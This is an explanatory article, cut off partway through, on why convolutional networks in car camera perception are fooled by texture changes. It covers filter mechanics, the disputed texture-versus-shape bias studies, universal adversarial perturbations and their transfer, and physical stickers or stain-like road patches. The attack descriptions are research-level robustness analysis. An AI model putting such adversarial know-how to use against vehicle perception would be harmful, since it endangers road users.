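# Why convolutional neural networks used in driving perception are susceptible to subtle texture perturbations

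## What is a texture perturbation, and how does a driving system's camera network process an image?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that applies the same small filters at every position of an image, layer after layer, and converts the results into a label, a set of boxes or some other description of the scene. Training on large collections of labelled images sets the filters' values. Self-driving cars, and many more that only assist a driver, use CNNs to find traffic signs, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and open road in their camera video.

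A texture perturbation is a change to the surface pattern of an object or image that leaves the object's outline, and its meaning to a person, the same. Such a change can alter a convolutional neural network's output, a weakness that people mostly do not share. If someone makes the change on purpose to get a wrong output, the altered input is called an adversarial example.

### One camera frame, from lens to steering

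Commercial driving systems are large and mostly secret, so a small one is easier to follow. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes small research cars that follow a marked track at one to two metres per second. The camera delivers 30 frames a second, each 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Software keeps the bottom half of each frame, where the road is, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the brightness values. The processed image goes into ResNet-18, a widely used CNN with 18 layers. In this system, the network's last stage outputs the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point in the image that the car should head for. A controller turns the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle and uses the vertical one to adjust speed.

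What enters the network is a block of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. The first layer slides its filters across this block. At every position it multiplies each number under the filter by the matching number in the filter and adds up the products. Take a six-by-six patch of grey image in which a bright painted stripe (brightness 140) crosses dark asphalt (40), and a filter with negative numbers on its left side and positive numbers on its right:

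```
Image patch                   Filter
40  40 140 140  40  40        -1  0  1
40  40 140 140  40  40        -1  0  1
40  40 140 140  40  40        -1  0  1
40  40 140 140  40  40
40  40 140 140  40  40
40  40 140 140  40  40

After the filter         After rectification     After pooling
300 300 -300 -300        300 300   0   0         300   0
300 300 -300 -300        300 300   0   0         300   0
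300 300 -300 -300        300 300   0   0
300 300 -300 -300        300 300   0   0
```

In the top left position, the filter covers two dark columns and one bright one. The left column contributes −120, the middle column 0 and the right column 420, for a sum of 300. Where the stripe ends and the asphalt begins again, the sum is −300, and on plain asphalt it would be 0. The filter therefore gives a positive number wherever brightness rises from left to right, and lane paint, a kerb or one stripe in a patterned surface could all produce the same 300.

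Two further operations follow. Rectification replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step of this kind, a stack of filter layers would be equivalent to one bigger linear filter, and depth would add nothing. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the map and discards the exact position of the edge within the block. (Shrinking a map this way can also turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, an effect called aliasing.)

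A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each producing its own map of responses, and each filter in the next layer takes all those maps as input. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) describes VGG-19, a CNN used in many texture experiments, as having 16 layers of three-by-three filters with rectification, interspersed with five pooling steps. Zeros added around the border, which the example above leaves out, keep each map the same size until the next pooling step.

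A unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, widens with depth in the network. A unit in VGG-19's first filter layer depends on a square three pixels across, and a unit in the second depends on a square five pixels across. Each pooling step then halves the width of the map, so moving one position across it covers twice as many pixels of the original image. The receptive field therefore reaches 14 pixels across by the fourth filter layer and 252 by the sixteenth, which is wider than a 224-pixel image. The early layers can respond only to small fragments, while the deepest ones could in principle respond to the whole outline of a truck. Whether training produces units that do so is disputed.

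The last stage depends on the task. To name an object, a network typically reduces its final maps to one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. To produce an output for every pixel, the network keeps the maps and enlarges them back towards the original resolution.

### What the outputs are for

A full-sized car asks more of its cameras than a point to steer towards. These are the main tasks.

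| Task | What the network outputs | What the car does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | A label for each sign, such as "stop" | Adjusts speed, plans a stop or warns the driver |
| Object detection | Boxes, each with a label and a confidence score | Follows other road users and brakes for them |
| Semantic segmentation | A class for every pixel: road, pavement, person, sky | Works out where there is free road |
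| Lane detection | The position of the lane lines | Keeps the car in its lane |
| Depth estimation | A distance for every pixel | Places objects in three dimensions |
| Optical flow | How far the content at each pixel moved since the last frame | Estimates the motion of the car and of things around it |

The driving stack is the chain of modules that runs from the sensors to the wheels. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and divides the stack into perception, planning and control. Each module treats the output of the one before it as correct, so an error in perception can cascade into a wrong trajectory and then into hard braking or a collision. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another such review, divides the stack more finely. Between detection and planning, a tracking module links the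 detections of one object across successive frames, and a prediction module estimates where that object will go next. Many cars also merge the camera's results with those of radar or of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues stress that a perturbation matters for safety only if its effect persists through all these steps and changes how the vehicle moves. A wrong label on a single frame may not affect the vehicle's movement at all.

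Their scheme leaves out end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions. The small cars of Nguyen and colleagues come close to that design. They have one camera and no tracking, and only limits on steering and speed check the network's output.

### Texture, shape and colour

"Texture" has a strict statistical meaning, though everyday speech and some of the papers use the word loosely. *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) describes texture images as homogeneous and built from repeated elements, usually with some randomness in their position, size, colour or orientation. Mathematically, a texture is a sample from a stationary random field, a random process whose statistics are the same at every position. Two patches from a photograph of asphalt may differ at every pixel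 but still have nearly the same average brightness, contrast and typical grain size. Foliage, gravel and the stripes of a crossing also fit this description, at least over a limited region.

It is harder to say which statistics matter. In 1962, the psychologist Béla Julesz proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if certain joint statistics of their pixels match. He and his colleagues later suggested that matching the statistics of pixel pairs would be enough, but then refuted this by constructing textures that looked plainly different even though the statistics of their pixel pairs, and even triples, matched.

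Gatys and colleagues took their statistics from a trained CNN instead. They recorded how strongly each filter in a layer responded at each position and computed, for every pair of filters,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. A large $G_{ij}$ means that filters $i$ and $j$ tend to respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the result keeps what occurs together and drops where it occurs. Starting from random noise, the researchers adjusted pixels until these numbers matched those of a real texture, and the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method did worse on very regular man-made surfaces such as brick walls.

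Brick walls are also an awkward case for the definition, because the corner of one brick is a shape but a thousand bricks seen from across the street form a texture. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) distinguish local shape, the relations between neighbouring edge fragments, from global shape, the form of the whole object. On a stop sign, the octagonal outline is global shape, one corner of the octagon or one stroke of the letter S is local shape, and the scratches and fine grain of the painted surface are texture.

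The red of the sign is colour. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) use a working definition of colour as whatever a network can learn from one pixel at a time. They enforced it with filters one pixel wide, which cannot register any pattern.

Other researchers define the cues by the operations that destroy them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut an image into a three-by-three grid and shuffle the pieces to disrupt global shape, and use a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape too. They suppress texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to grey. No such operation fully removes one cue while leaving the others intact. They measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture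 signal in place and removed around a fifth of the shape signal. Their definition of texture is also wider than the statistical one because it includes fine surface detail generally. It covers a single long scratch, for example, which would hardly qualify as texture for Portilla and Simoncelli. Some of the disagreement over how much CNNs depend on texture arises because studies define it differently.

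### Faint noise, odd stickers and ordinary dirt

Texture perturbations can reach a camera network in different ways. *Digital perturbations* change the pixel values after the camera has taken the picture. The change typically covers the whole frame and is too faint to see. To apply one to a moving car, an attacker must already have access to the car's software. Nguyen and colleagues assume this access and insert the altered frame just before the network. An attacker with that access has simpler options. In the same experiments, the researchers also overwrote the steering commands directly, which pushed the car off course with almost no extra computing. Digital perturbations therefore matter less as a practical threat than as a way to measure how much a network's output can change when its input barely does.

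*Physical perturbations* are patterns placed on a real object, or projected onto it, and then photographed by the camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists patterns printed on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs, and patches on the road disguised as stains. These patterns have to be plainly visible, because a change of a few brightness levels would be lost in printing, changing light and camera noise. Many of them are texture only in a loose sense, because black and white stickers, for example, also add new edges and corners, which are local shape.

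*Wear and dirt* also change a surface's texture, as with mud on a sign, faded paint, tyre marks, patched asphalt or wet leaves. No one has tuned these changes to fool a network, so they are not adversarial examples. They show how well a network performs under chance changes, whereas an optimised pattern shows something nearer its worst case, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other. Attackers can also use wear, because a pattern that looks like a stain is harder to notice on a road that is already stained.

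"Subtle" means different things for digital and physical perturbations. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that what causes the error may be "imperceptible or innocuous to humans". A person comparing the original image with a subtly perturbed digital copy would struggle to find the difference. A subtle physical perturbation can be visible as long as it looks innocuous, like the stain on the road, which the driver sees but has no reason to think about.

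### How large a change, and what the attacker knows

Researchers limit the size of a digital perturbation in advance by setting a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they allow to any single pixel value. Pixel values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range. With this budget, a grey asphalt pixel with a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. Each of the three colour channels can change separately, so a pixel of (120, 118, 115) could become (128, 110, 123), a slightly different grey that few people would notice. But all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image can change at once, each in whichever direction most increases the network's error.

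A small perturbation can still be visible. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, an influential paper from 2016, used a budget of 10 on the same scale and called its perturbations "quasi-imperceptible". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, explains that the paper used "quasi" because a distortion of 4% is often just perceptible to people. A per-pixel budget also makes little sense for a sticker, which may turn a pixel from black to white. It is more natural to limit the area a sticker covers or how odd it looks.

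That 2016 paper, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced a further idea that matters for driving. Most digital attacks compute a fresh perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern $v$ that changes the network's output on most images. Formally, if $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label a network gives to image $x$, then $v$ must satisfy

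$$\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition keeps every pixel within the budget. The second requires the label to change on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. To find such a pattern, the researchers went through 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do it, then trimmed the total back to the budget. They tested the finished patterns on 50,000 images not used to build them, and between 78% and 94% of the labels changed, depending on the network. These figures include harmless swaps between similar categories, so they measure instability rather than danger. In a car, the advantage of a universal pattern is speed, because it only has to be added to each frame. At 30 frames a second, there are 33 milliseconds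 to process each frame, and when Nguyen and colleagues ran an attack that recomputes its perturbation in several steps, the car's frame rate dropped noticeably.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the network's design and its training data. That is rarely realistic, and according to NIST the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of the internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Someone who rents a car can do this crudely by holding a sign in front of it and watching the dashboard. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its learned numbers.

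An attacker without access to the target network can also build a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured transfer for their universal patterns across six CNNs. A pattern made for one network changed between 39% and 74% of the labels when they applied it to another. Patterns made for VGG-19 transferred comparatively well, changing at least 53% of the labels on every other network. All six networks were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, which makes transfer easier than it would be to a carmaker's private network with private training data.

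## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

Researchers usually thought that a trained CNN's early layers respond to edges, its middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and its late layers combine parts into whole objects. If so, changing an object's surface pattern should do little harm as long as its outline survives. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that these networks rely more on texture than on global shape. ImageNet, a standard training set for image classifiers, is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Burgert and colleagues rejected the texture-bias claim in a 2025 paper. The dispute matters here because if a network identifies a truck mainly by its surface, a texture perturbation is an obvious way to fool it.

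### A cat in elephant skin

In the simplest test, Geirhos and colleagues removed texture by using black silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But these images look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, and that difference alone might explain the result. The researchers therefore made images that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

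Their method, style transfer, builds on the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues. Style transfer adjusts an image until its filter-pair statistics match those of a texture photograph, while keeping other filter responses close to those of an object photograph. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and truck. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which shape and texture agree.

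Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The study's total of 97 observers covers nine experiments, and only ten people took the main cue-conflict test. The score ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
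|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks are CNNs trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 trained on a different collection of photographs showed a similar preference for texture, so ImageNet is not the only cause. Another ten people were told to name the texture and ignore the shape, but they still leaned substantially towards shape.

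In a control experiment, the researchers pasted textures into object silhouettes instead of using style transfer, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. They consider these images harder to interpret, but the difference suggests that the size of the effect depends on how one creates the conflict between shape and texture.

### How far small patches go

A preference for texture would make sense if local evidence were enough for the training task, and it nearly is. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 by replacing many of its three-by-three filters with filters one pixel wide. No unit in the resulting networks, called BagNets, has a receptive field wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. For each patch $x_p$ of that size, the network computes a list of features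 $f(x_p)$ and weighs them up as evidence for each class $c$. It then averages over all $N$ patches:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

The formula does not include a patch's position, so the network cannot use the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that the network would treat five unconnected wheels as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

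Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50. The figures are top-5 accuracies, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The last column gives accuracy on an altered version of ImageNet, described below.

| Network | Widest receptive field | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
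| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | not capped | 92.9% | 79.0% |

If only the top prediction counts, the gap widens, with accuracy of about 61% for BagNet-33 and 76% for ResNet-50. Still, a network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels can sort photographs into 1,000 categories fairly well. Evidently, a network needs to learn little about the outlines of whole objects to do fairly well on ImageNet.

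Ordinary networks do not necessarily ignore outlines, although VGG-16 comes close. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images so that their textures remained but their overall shapes did not, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The network also combined evidence from regions more than 30 pixels apart almost as if they were independent. Distant regions interacted more in deeper networks, including ResNet-50.

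Local cues can be shapes as well as textures. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye, a beak or a few printed letters, and such patches often supplied the strongest evidence. The BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, largely by human fingers, which are local shapes, against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The BagNet results therefore support the view that local cues are enough for ImageNet, but they don't show which local cues matter most.

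### Taking the texture out of the training data

Geirhos and colleagues next asked whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the training data. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a pool of 79,434. The new textures are unrelated to the objects, so texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs achieved 16.4% top-5 accuracy on these images. When trained on the stylized images, ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, but BagNet-9, which uses only small image patches, reached 10.0%. This confirms that small patches are no longer enough to identify the objects.

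Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices in the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. The network even scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, though this figure flatters the method a little, because training began from a network that had already learned from ordinary ImageNet. Still, the same architecture can end up with either preference, so convolution alone does not dictate the choice. (Whether such training protects a driving network is a separate matter.)

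The 81% could reflect better use of shape or worse use of texture, since either raises a network's shape share. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used a test in which ignoring texture does not help. An image generator produced 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network can tell them apart only by the arrangement, and it scores only if it names both animals correctly.

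An ordinary ResNet-50 got 16.67% of the pairs right, compared with about 1% for guessing. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%. The best of the 86 networks tested were not CNNs and reached about 78%. Training on stylised images greatly increased the share of shape choices but had little to no effect on this score. Such training seems to teach a network to disregard surface pattern, but not much about how the parts of an object fit together. The test images are generated paintings in black on grey, so unfamiliarity may lower the scores of networks trained on photographs, but that would not explain why stylised training helps so little.

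### The challenge of 2025

Burgert and colleagues object to three features of the cue-conflict design. First, the texture images contain more than texture. A "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles, and style transfer copies colours and bits of outline as well as texture. Second, style transfer covers the whole frame, including the background, so a network that adds up evidence across positions receives far more of the texture cue than of the shape cue. Third, human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered those who were undecided towards shape.

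*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds measurements to these objections. In the study, 88 people identified the shapes and textures in a sample of the original cue-conflict images. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People may have favoured shape in the cue-conflict test partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

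The CNNs struggled too, naming the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21% when they could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They still favoured texture, but that result rests on the minority of images where they named either one. Kim and colleagues also note that a ratio hides how little a network recognises, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

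They then built a new set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately, and ResNet-50's texture bias dropped from 0.77 to 0.49, almost an even split. This is partly because they chose ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture. But the result does show the network can use shape when shape is clear and nothing competes with it.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained on 800 photographs from 16 categories. To weaken global shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide. To weaken local shape, they used a six-by-six grid with pieces about 37 pixels wide. To weaken texture, they smoothed the photographs with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing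 from written category names instead of icons, and each saw only one version of any photograph.

The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
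| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage to the standard ResNet-50, from which Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With longer training and more varied image alterations, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy under this disruption instead of 28%, so the architecture alone does not determine this weakness. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, did slightly better, but EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 were as fragile as the standard ResNet-50 despite modern training.

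The 80% figure for texture depends on an easy task. A ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs with high confidence, and the network only had to tell dogs from trucks. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more, but removing texture took away more than a third of it, which is hard to call minor. The network relied on texture most for categories such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, which makes sense if it has to separate that breed from dozens of other dogs with similar outlines.

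### Do the two kinds of damage compare?

The comparison is unfair because the shuffling removes more shape than the filter removes texture. The bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture signal, whereas the six-by-six shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape signal by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle is the stronger intervention.

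Shuffling also adds false edges at the seams between pieces, and a six-by-six grid has ten straight seams across the picture. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by pasting only the seams, as lines two pixels wide, onto unshuffled images. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle. With a four-by-four grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. They rightly say that seams cannot explain the whole loss, but on these figures seams account for roughly half of it in the standard network, even allowing for the pasted lines slightly interrupting real edges. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the seams of the eight-by-eight grid, so false edges affected it far less.

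This control experiment may be more informative about texture perturbations than the main result. A regular grid of thin lines left almost the whole object visible but reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly half.

The most direct reply came in July 2026. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described every image with fixed, hand-designed measurements of its pattern at several scales, with no neural network involved. For each type and strength of alteration they computed $J$, the spread between category averages divided by the spread within categories, and from it

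$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. At matching levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when blur removed texture than when a warp disrupted shape. This result reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

The reversal is less decisive than it sounds, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which softens the edges of objects as well as their surfaces, and replaced shuffling with a smooth warp that bends an outline without cutting it. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from the warp. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under the warp. The choice of alterations may therefore explain much of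 the new ranking. The researchers also fitted the damage scale to the same 800 images they then altered, so some of the measured damage may come from a poorer fit rather than lost information.

Whether texture or local shape matters more thus depends on how one removes each. The two are also hard to separate at this scale, since a blur strong enough to erase the grain of a surface also erodes its finest edges. Giving up on a single ranking would be reasonable.

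### Reliance is not sensitivity

Even if Burgert and colleagues' ranking is right and CNNs rely only modestly on texture, a texture perturbation could still fool them. *Reliance* is how much accuracy a network loses when a cue disappears, which is different from *sensitivity*, or how much its output changes when someone alters the cue.

A toy network makes the difference plain. Let it answer "stop sign" whenever

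$$m = 3s + t > 0$$

where $s$ is the evidence from local shape and $t$ the evidence from texture, and let both equal 1 for an ordinary stop sign. Then $m = 4$. Removing the texture sets $t$ to 0, which leaves $m = 3$ and the answer correct. On signs like this one, the network loses no accuracy without texture, so its measured reliance on texture is zero. Now let an attacker paint a pattern that drives $t$ to −4. The total becomes −1 and the sign is no longer a stop sign, although its shape has not changed. Taking a cue away removes only the support it normally gives, whereas altering it can turn it into evidence for something else. How far an attacker can push $t$ depends on the network's filters, and no suppression experiment measures that.

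The published results fit this picture. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter weakened texture, while an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed a foreign texture in 78% of its cue-conflict decisions, and these results are compatible. The cue-conflict test comes closer to measuring sensitivity, but it swaps in an entirely different, plainly visible texture, so it provides little evidence about subtle changes. The faint universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are better evidence because they changed most of the labels that several CNNs gave while leaving the visible texture of every object almost unchanged.

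A network's sensitivity to small perturbations can also change without a change in its preference for shape or texture. Kim and colleagues examined 12 ResNet-50 networks whose training included deliberately perturbed images, which makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes. On the study's new images, these networks showed no significant shift in preference between shape and texture. If a preference for texture were the only reason that small perturbations work, we would expect sensitivity and preference to change together.

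### What the two sides agree on

Data from the two main papers indicate that standard CNNs rely heavily on local evidence and make limited use of the whole object's shape, although the papers' titles contradict each other. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when its input was cut into nine pieces and shuffled. In the same test, filtering out half the texture reduced its accuracy slightly more than shuffling did.

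Baker and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2018 with different tests. The CNN they tested could not identify glass figurines or outline drawings, though it got some silhouettes right. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by members of the group, reports that they also scrambled the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. It concludes that the networks use local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape. "No access" is probably slightly too strong, since ResNet-50 solved one in six of Doshi and colleagues' anagram pairs.

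The shuffling results also roughly indicate the size of the features ResNet-50 uses. It still recognised objects when the pieces were 75 pixels wide but failed when they were 37 pixels wide, though false edges contributed to the failure. Much of what it uses therefore seems to span tens of pixels in a 224-pixel image, which is coarser than surface grain and smaller than most of the objects. Paint, stickers and dirt can change a patch of that size without altering an object's outline.

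All of these tests used pictures in which one object usually fills much of the frame, but how much a network relies on each cue depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, where a field or a housing estate is almost a texture, filtering out texture reduced its performance much more than it had on everyday photographs. With medical images, colour mattered more. A road scene contains both compact objects such as signs and wide surfaces such as asphalt, so reliance on each cue has to be measured in networks trained for driving.

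## How much do networks trained on street scenes depend on texture?

The disputed results on ImageNet photographs may not carry over to driving. An ImageNet network labels one object per picture, while a driving network also has to locate objects and often trace their edges, and texture seems a poor guide to an edge. Street scenes are also more uniform, with road at the bottom, sky at the top and perhaps 20 categories instead of 1,000. Traffic signs, which are among the most important objects, are standardised to differ in outline, colour and symbol, so a network could learn them with hardly any use of texture.

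Most measurements of cue use in street-scene networks concern semantic segmentation, where the network gives every pixel a class. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For a class $c$, let $P_c$ be the pixels that the network labels as $c$ and $G_c$ the pixels that really belong to it. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap G_c|}{|P_c \cup G_c|}$$

Suppose a truck covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000 pixels as truck, 800 of them correctly. The two areas together cover 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 800/1,200, or 67%. Mean IoU is the average over all classes, so thin poles count as much as the road.

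### One cue at a time

Mütze and colleagues trained separate networks on different cues, using three image datasets. Cityscapes contains photographs taken from a car in 50 mostly German cities, with 2,975 training images and 19 classes. The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record 20,000 training images with 15 classes. PASCAL Context contains everyday indoor and outdoor photographs.

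To isolate texture, they cut out patches of each class and assembled them into single-class mosaics, such as all road or all foliage. They then divided blank images into irregular cells and filled each cell from the mosaic of a randomly chosen class, so that a cell's outline gives no clue to its class. To isolate shape, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which smooths an image by spreading colour along edges but hardly across them. Asphalt becomes a flat grey area with its border mostly intact. Because this method keeps colour, they also made plain edge maps. For colour alone, they used the one-pixel filters described earlier.

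They trained a fairly small segmentation CNN, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-18 backbone, on each version, starting from random weights so that the networks couldn't use cues learned from ImageNet. They tested networks trained on grey or colour-only copies on the same kind of copy, and all the others on ordinary images. The table gives mean IoU in per cent.

| Cues available in training | Cityscapes | CARLA | PASCAL Context |
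|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| All, but in grey | 64.2 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| Shape and brightness | 27.9 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Texture and brightness | 17.9 | 46.1 | 18.4 |
| Edges only | 13.4 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Colour of single pixels | 11.3 | 15.6 | 4.9 |

On Cityscapes, shape with colour scored twice as high as texture with colour. Mütze and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates, and edges alone did indeed score lower than texture. Much of the lead of shape depends on colour, which added 14 points to shape and brightness. Yet a network that had shape and texture lost only one point when its images were grey. Colour probably stands in for texture here, because either can indicate what a region is made of, while an outline mainly indicates where it ends.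 (The transformer they tested ranked the cues in nearly the same order.)

The absolute scores should be read with caution because most of these networks were tested on textured, fully detailed scenes but had not trained on any. When the researchers converted the test images to edge maps as well, the edge network's score on Cityscapes rose from 13.4% to 55.8%. The shape-and-colour network gained less, from 42.2% to 48.5%. The texture network has no equivalent check, because turning a test photograph into a texture mosaic requires knowing which pixels belong to which class. It also trained on cells in random positions, so it could not learn that sky sits above road, whereas the smoothed images kept the layout of the street. The texture network's score of 20.1% therefore probably underestimates how much surfaces can contribute.

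### Large surfaces and small objects

The texture-and-colour network labelled 72% of all Cityscapes pixels correctly despite a mean IoU of 20%, because it had learned mainly road, buildings and vegetation, which fill most of the frame. The shape-and-colour network could recognise most of the 19 classes.

Mütze and colleagues also measured the percentage of pixels labelled correctly, separately for pixels near boundaries (within four pixels of another class) and pixels in the interior of a region.

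| | Interior: shape | Interior: texture | Boundary: shape | Boundary: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 88.6 | 75.1 | 56.5 | 37.2 |
| CARLA | 82.6 | 89.8 | 70.4 | 47.9 |
| PASCAL Context | 56.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 26.0 |

Both the shape network and the texture network had access to colour. On real streets, the texture network scored 13 points below the shape network inside regions and 19 points below it at their boundaries, so texture was more useful inside regions than at boundaries, but still less useful than shape. In the simulator, the texture network did better than the shape network inside regions.

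The researchers then trained a small network to weight the two outputs at every pixel. It gave more weight to the shape network near boundaries and to the texture network inside larger regions. On CARLA, the combination reached a mean IoU of 78.1%, far above either network alone. In the simulator, the texture network found most of the large road areas, much of which the shape network missed, while the shape network did better on small objects. This makes sense for a CNN, because smoothed asphalt far from any edge is a flat grey patch that could equally be a wall. A distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that nearly all of them lie near the outline.

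### Removing texture from an ordinary network's input

Training a network on one cue alone shows how much information that cue carries, but not how much a network trained with every cue relies on it. Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, trained a CNN to segment ordinary Cityscapes images into 14 classes, then tested it on smoothed images. Its mean IoU fell from 72.6% to 19.5% with mild smoothing and to 9.6% with strong smoothing.

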